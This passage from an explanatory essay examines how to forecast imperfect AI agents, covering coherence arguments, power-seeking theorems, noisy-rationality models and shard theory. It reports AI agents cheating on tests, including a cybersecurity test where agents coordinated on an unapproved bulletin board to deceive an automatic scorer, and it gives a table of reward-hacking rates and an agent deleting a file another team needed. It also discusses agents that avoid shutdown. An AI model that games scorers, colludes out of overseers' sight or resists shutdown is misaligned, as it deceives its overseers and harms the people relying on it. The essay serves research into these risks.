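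Contact between agents could supply both triggers, as the LessWrong post suggested, though with some uncertainty about the details. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

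It is also hard to tell whether a cheating model has departed from the objective that training rewarded or only from the one its developers intended. If the tests used in training had similar loopholes, cheating earned rewards there too, and the model would be departing only from what its developers intended, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

### Do the most capable models cheat most?

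If all models had similar wrong goals and differed only in how well they searched, the strongest should cheat most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, found nothing of the kind. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and 20 models. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal gives the results:

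| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. The simple prediction fails, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are also the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

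This does not show that better search is harmless, because the models also differ in their training, which may have penalized cheating in one model and accidentally rewarded it in another. Suppose one company's model cheats in 0.5% of runs when it thinks briefly and 1% when it thinks for longer, while a weaker model from another company cheats in 40% and 60% of runs respectively. Both models cheat more when they think for longer, but the stronger one still cheats far less.

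Stronger models may also have less to gain from cheating, because they can do more tasks properly. In Palisade's chess test, by contrast, no honest strategy could win. A fairer comparison would give a single model the same tasks with different amounts of time to think. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers suitable tasks, with built-in loopholes whose use a program can reliably detect.

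GPT-6.2 Astra could probably have found the cheats in the Gray Swan scenarios, since much weaker models did. It more likely behaved well because its training gave it a goal or a habit that rules them out. These scenarios cannot test whether that goal or habit would also rule out a cheat too difficult for any current model to find.

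## How can one predict an AI system that is not optimal?

Tests like Gray Swan's cover only situations somebody has thought to set up. A developer who plans to give an agent more time, new tools or an unfamiliar task has to forecast how it will behave. The simplest method is to assume the agent will do whatever best serves its goal.

### Assuming that the system is optimal

This method requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. A weak chess player can safely predict that a strong program will win, but can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play just as well. The method can also give useful numbers for a slightly imperfect system. For example, Parker's prediction for the dung flies was only about five minutes too long.

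The method fails badly when a system has a consistent weakness, as KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show.

The forecaster also has to know the goal, and a mistake about the goal can partly cancel a mistake about how well the system plans. Suppose the delivery robot makes 80 deliveries a day. An engineer who thinks that it values deliveries and plans perfectly will predict 100. An engineer who knows that it values beeps, but still assumes perfect planning, will predict that it goes to the basement and delivers nothing. Correcting the goal makes the error four times as large unless the engineer also allows for the planner's limits.

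### Does avoiding losses turn an agent into a maximizer?

*Coherence arguments* are a reason to expect capable systems to come close to this ideal. According to these arguments, an agent that never throws away something it values must behave as if it maximizes *expected utility*. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

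Yudkowsky presents the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because pineapple would need a higher utility than mushroom, onion a higher one than pineapple, and mushroom a higher one than onion.

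Another example is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one child but refuses to spend $100,000 on a machine that saves three people, the same money could have saved more lives. An administrator who avoids all such waste will act as if each life had a consistent price, even without thinking of a number, though large purchases complicate this.

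Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He suggests that a much more intelligent machine may still look coherent to people because they can't see its mistakes. But a person learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo, which is a reason not to rely on people being unable to find such mistakes.

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is an action, we can define

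$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches maximizes this function perfectly, and nobody can exploit it. So knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't tell us whether it will gather resources, resist shutdown or only twitch. Shah accepts that people may build goal-directed systems, but coherence alone does not imply that they will.

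One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but proposes calling a system goal-directed if its goal gives a shorter way to predict its behaviour than a description of its mechanism does. "It will try to win" predicts a great deal about a chess program, whereas the twitching robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches.

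John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *a simple toy coherence theorem* that coherence rules out some behaviour if the agent values only how things end. Suppose a robot can finish the day in any of three rooms and can always move from any room to any other. If it always stays in the room where it starts, it chooses each room over the other two when it starts there, so its behaviour is optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable. The theorem does not cover agents that also value what happens along the way, so a robot that values saving its battery could have a good reason to stay where it is.

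Wentworth and Lorell add that the result extends to imperfect agents. An agent that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value can choose inconsistently between two states only if their values differ by at most about $\epsilon$. This constraint weakens as the shortfall grows, so a system that gets 80% of the achievable value can choose inconsistently between states whose values differ by a fairly large amount.

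In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objects that Shah asks which behaviour is logically possible, when what matters is which behaviour is likely. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Some strange utility function fits these purchases. But if the assistant prefers having more money and better gym access, it has ended up paying a dollar more than the original price for worse access. The assistant, its makers or its competitors then have a reason to correct or replace that behaviour, and the corrected version will probably pursue ordinary goals more effectively. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

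### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems usually cited do not establish what AI researchers claim. The best-known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not cover losing money, and the separate arguments about sure losses need their own assumptions.

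Thornley focuses on the *completeness* axiom, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent could instead have a *preferential gap* between two options. An agent that is indifferent between a painting and a holiday will prefer whichever one comes with an extra dollar, but an agent with a preferential gap between them may still prefer neither.

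Such an agent could be exploited if it traded the painting for the holiday, then traded the holiday for the same painting with a scratched frame. It can avoid this by never accepting anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the holiday, which doesn't violate any of its preferences because it never preferred the scratched painting.

Defenders reply that Thornley defines coherence theorems too narrowly. Wentworth and Lorell maintain that coherence concerns what a system chooses, regardless of its other attitudes. But their theorem assumes an agent whose choices depend only on the time and the current state, so it doesn't cover an agent whose choices also depend on what it has previously refused.

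Coherence arguments are therefore most useful for predicting an agent that already cares about distant outcomes and can correct its own wasteful behavior. Training that rewards results makes such agents more likely. The forecaster still has to find out the agent's goal by other means.

### Keeping options open

Some forecasts may be possible without knowing the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one final state can expect a reward of 0.5. An agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes can expect 0.67, because it takes the better one.

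Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on symmetry. Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying to a ghost or by reaching a cherry or an apple. If an assignment of rewards makes death the best outcome, swapping the rewards for death and the cherry makes the cherry best. Because there are more ways to survive than to die, survival is optimal for most assignments. The researchers prove that, under suitable symmetry conditions, optimal agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown for the same reason.

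"Most" here means most ways of rearranging rewards, whether or not a developer would choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good rewards. The results also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. They depend on the agent's time horizon too, because an option that leads to many later possibilities has no special advantage if the agent cares only about the next reward. The researchers also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most rewards.

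The largest gap is between optimal agents and real ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the comparison of power from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones, but that doesn't help predict a system that is far from optimal.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement of optimality and ask whether changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$. If every setting that favours $A$ has $n$ rearranged versions that favour $B$, and these versions are all allowed and no two are the same, then settings that favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to one.

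In the Pac-Man example, $A$ is death and $B$ contains the two fruits. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer dies in two of them and survives in four, so $n$ is 2.

An agent doesn't need to maximize anything to show this tendency. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 4 has an even chance of dying in four of the six cases and always survives in the other two, so on average it dies a third of the time. The maximizer and an agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random both die equally often. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes, and it appears even in an agent with no competence. Whether an agent can defeat attempts to shut it down is a separate question.

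Turner and Tadepalli also give an example that fails the condition, a "stubborn" procedure that chooses $A$ whatever its settings. The delivery robot is stubborn about its off switch because its planner examines only routes past doors named on parcels. Changing what the robot values will not make it disable the switch. To apply the theorem to a real system, a researcher has to show that changes in training would redirect the system toward the outcomes in question. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will make this easier. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramár adapted the approach to trained agents by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, though they still assumed that the agent had learned a goal.

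Turner later admitted in online comments to fantasizing about retracting the 2019 paper, because readers treated theorems about optimal policies as evidence about trained systems. Turner still endorsed the 2022 paper as correct and relevant, but did not trust people to apply it properly. The theorems support the modest forecast that survival and resources will be useful for many of the goals that a flexible system could pursue. They don't give a probability that any particular trained model will seek power.

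### Treating mistakes as noise

A common way to model an imperfect agent is to assume that it usually chooses well but sometimes slips, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. Researchers often call this *Boltzmann rationality*. The probability of an action $a$ with utility $U(a)$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}},$$

where the sum covers all the available actions and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect maximizer.

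Suppose two actions have utilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and $\beta$ is 5. Their weights are $e^5 \approx 148$ and $e^4 \approx 55$, so the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. If the worse action had a utility of 0.6, that share would rise to 88%.

The rule's predictions depend on how the forecaster counts options. If the worse action comes in ten slightly different versions, each with a utility of 0.8, the agent picks the better action only 21% of the time. The forecaster can avoid this by grouping similar actions, but then the prediction depends on the grouping.

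A more serious problem is that many mistakes are not random. The basement is worth 1.0 to the delivery robot and its usual route is worth 0.8, measured in hundreds of beeps. The rule predicts that the robot will go to the basement on 73% of days, but it never goes, because its planner doesn't evaluate that plan. Any positive $\beta$ makes the better of two options more likely than not, so adjusting $\beta$ can't fix the prediction. An analyst who trusted the rule would conclude that the robot dislikes something about the basement.

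### Can behaviour reveal the goal?

That analyst has mistaken a flaw in planning for a preference. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out this kind of mistake. They describe an agent as a goal combined with a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many different pairs of goal and planner produce the same actions.

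For example, suppose the robot reaches a junction and turns left toward the parcel's recipient instead of right toward a rubbish bin. It may value deliveries and choose the best option it sees, or it may value throwing parcels away and always choose the worst option by its own standard. Both explanations predict a left turn here and at every similar junction.

Noise does not help to separate the two explanations. If the left and right turns have utilities of 1.0 and 0.8 and $\beta$ is 5, the robot turns left 73% of the time. If the utilities are −1.0 and −0.8 and $\beta$ is −5, the products $\beta U$ are the same, so the robot turns left just as often. The predictions differ only when the planner changes. If an upgrade raises $\beta$ from 5 to 10, the robot turns left 88% of the time. If an upgrade instead repairs the perverse planner, changing $\beta$ from −5 to 5, the robot turns left 27%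 of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity is not enough to pick out the ordinary explanation, even though it may seem simpler. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A planner that carries out the observed behaviour, paired with no goal, needs hardly any more than that. The same is true of Shah's utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent does. An explanation with a sensible goal and realistic planning flaws usually takes longer to describe.

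Observers therefore need assumptions that they cannot get from the behaviour alone. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the robot that always works against its own goal, but the same assumption misled the analyst about the basement. Another approach is to study the planner on tasks where the goal is known, then assume that it has the same flaws elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested versions of this idea in simulations in 2019 and found that it could help, though it also relied on strong assumptions.

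Engineers can also assume that more computation brings a system closer to its own goal. If the robot goes to the basement when given more planning time, its earlier deliveries look like a side effect of searching poorly for beeps. Finally, engineers can look inside the network, as researchers did with Sokoban, to see which plans it evaluates and how it selects one. They still have to decide which internal numbers count as a goal, but changing those numbers and observing the result gives much better evidence than behaviour alone.

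### Do language models act as if they have a utility function?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many choices between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. A single set of utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and larger models less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When outcomes were uncertain, larger models' choices also followed expected utility more closely. This suggests that at least some of the consistency described in coherence arguments increases with capability.

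Forcing a model to choose between two options makes its preferences look complete. To apply Thornley's distinction between indifference and a preferential gap, researchers can then add a small bonus to one option. If the model was indifferent, it should now prefer the improved option. If its choice remains as unpredictable as before, it may have a preferential gap.

The wording of the question also matters. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the preferences leading models expressed changed considerably with the format of the test. A model that chooses A over B in one layout and B over A in another has no stable utility for the two, unless the layout itself is part of what it values. Shah's construction shows that one can always define a utility function that includes the layout, but such a function doesn't help predict what the model will choose.

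Even if a model's answers are stable, they may not predict its actions. In experiments by Schmied and colleagues, a language model often calculated which button it should press and then pressed another. A stronger test would be to estimate a model's utilities from its answers, then check whether they predict what it does as an agent when the preferred outcome takes many steps to reach.

### Predicting from training history

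Turner proposed a different starting point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the trained network doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli also note in a footnote to their paper that reward shapes how a network generalizes but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

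Suppose the delivery robot could earn unlimited reward by tampering with the computer that records its score. If it never tried this in training, no update strengthened the habit of tampering, so a forecaster who looks at its training history will expect it to keep following beeps. One who assumes that it maximizes reward will instead expect it to tamper as soon as it can.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into *shard theory*. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A child who enjoys juice may develop one shard that is active when juice is in sight and another that is active when a parent is nearby. The child's behaviour depends on which shards are active and how they combine, so it need not follow any single goal.

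Turner and colleagues found something similar in 2023 in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how far away the cheese was. The researchers also found internal numbers that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the network by changing them. "It seeks cheese" and "it seeks the corner" are each poor forecasts alone, but a forecast that combines them and accounts for the cheese's position does better.

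Critics object that some systems do optimize reward directly. A program that predicts the reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction will pursue predicted reward, whatever habits it also has. Language models can also learn what a grader is and how it works, and training may then reward them for thinking about the grader. The cybersecurity agents that looked for ways to deceive an automatic scorer had apparently learned to care about the score, if only as a means to something else. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

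Shard theory also risks explaining everything after the fact, much as Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of doing. An observer who sees the robot do something odd can always propose another shard. To predict behavior with the theory, a researcher has to specify in advance which situations activate each shard and how strong it is. That is feasible in a small maze, but developers of large language models can't review every training episode by hand, and outsiders seldom see the data.

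The coherence argument also applies here. If two influences repeatedly undo each other's work, a capable agent has a reason to settle the conflict, and it may end up with more consistent goals than its training history suggests. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described a broader approach, which is to consider what motives would have led to behaviour that training reinforced. A model might pursue the reward itself, pursue some other long-term goal that makes a high score useful, or have a patchwork of drives that happens to score well. All three can do equally well in training, so knowing a model's training history narrows the possibilities but isn't enough to tell which of them is true.

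### Four forecasts for one robot

Suppose an engineer has so far kept the basement locked and knows that the delivery robot responds to beeps. The engineer is considering three changes: giving the robot ten times as long to plan, giving it a key to the basement, and moving it to the hospital, where the tags hang between neighbouring doors. The engineer's predictions about these changes depend on how they model the robot.

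| Assumption about the robot | More time to plan | A key to the basement | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans perfectly for beeps | No change | It goes straight to the spare tags | It collects every available beep, even if parcels go to the wrong door |
| It chooses noisily among all plans | No change, unless time raises $\beta$ | It goes to the spare tags on most days | It usually picks plans with more beeps |
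| It searches for beeps within limits | It collects more beeps, perhaps through a sudden change of plan | It goes there only if its search includes the basement | It finds some beeps and misses others |
| It follows learned habits | Little change | It ignores the key unless something in training was similar | It repeats old routines, even where they earn no beeps |

Giving the robot more time to plan can help an engineer tell limited search from habit, but the engineer should count both beeps and deliveries. If both rise, the extra search is helping with the intended task. If beeps rise while deliveries fall, the robot is getting better at pursuing the wrong goal. If neither changes, the robot may be following habits, or it may already have found the best plan its search can reach.

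The engineer can test for noise by changing the stakes. With $\beta = 5$, doubling the difference in utility from 0.2 to 0.4 should raise the share of better choices from 73% to 88%. A robot that makes the same mistake at both levels probably has a blind spot. Varied errors (high error-incoherence) would not be enough to confirm the noisy rule, because a robot that guesses also makes varied errors.

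Psychologists have a test that separates habits from plans. In experiments by Adams and Dickinson in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and the researchers then paired the sugar with illness. Some rats pressed less afterwards. The lever gave no sugar during the test, so these rats must have been using what they already knew about the outcome. Rats with much longer training kept pressing. The engineer could run a similar test by switching off one door's tag and updating the robot's map. A robot that plans for beeps should skip that door on its next trip, while one that follows habits will keep going there until more training changes the habit.

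A real network may do both. The Sokoban network improved with more time, as one would expect from limited search, while Leela passed over winning lines it had already found because it preferred safe moves. The engineer may also need different forecasts for different decisions. The robot's record of 80 a day is the best guide for scheduling tomorrow's deliveries in the same building. When deciding whether to hand over the key, the engineer should also consider what a perfect planner for beeps would do with it, because the robot fails to use the basement now but may start to later.
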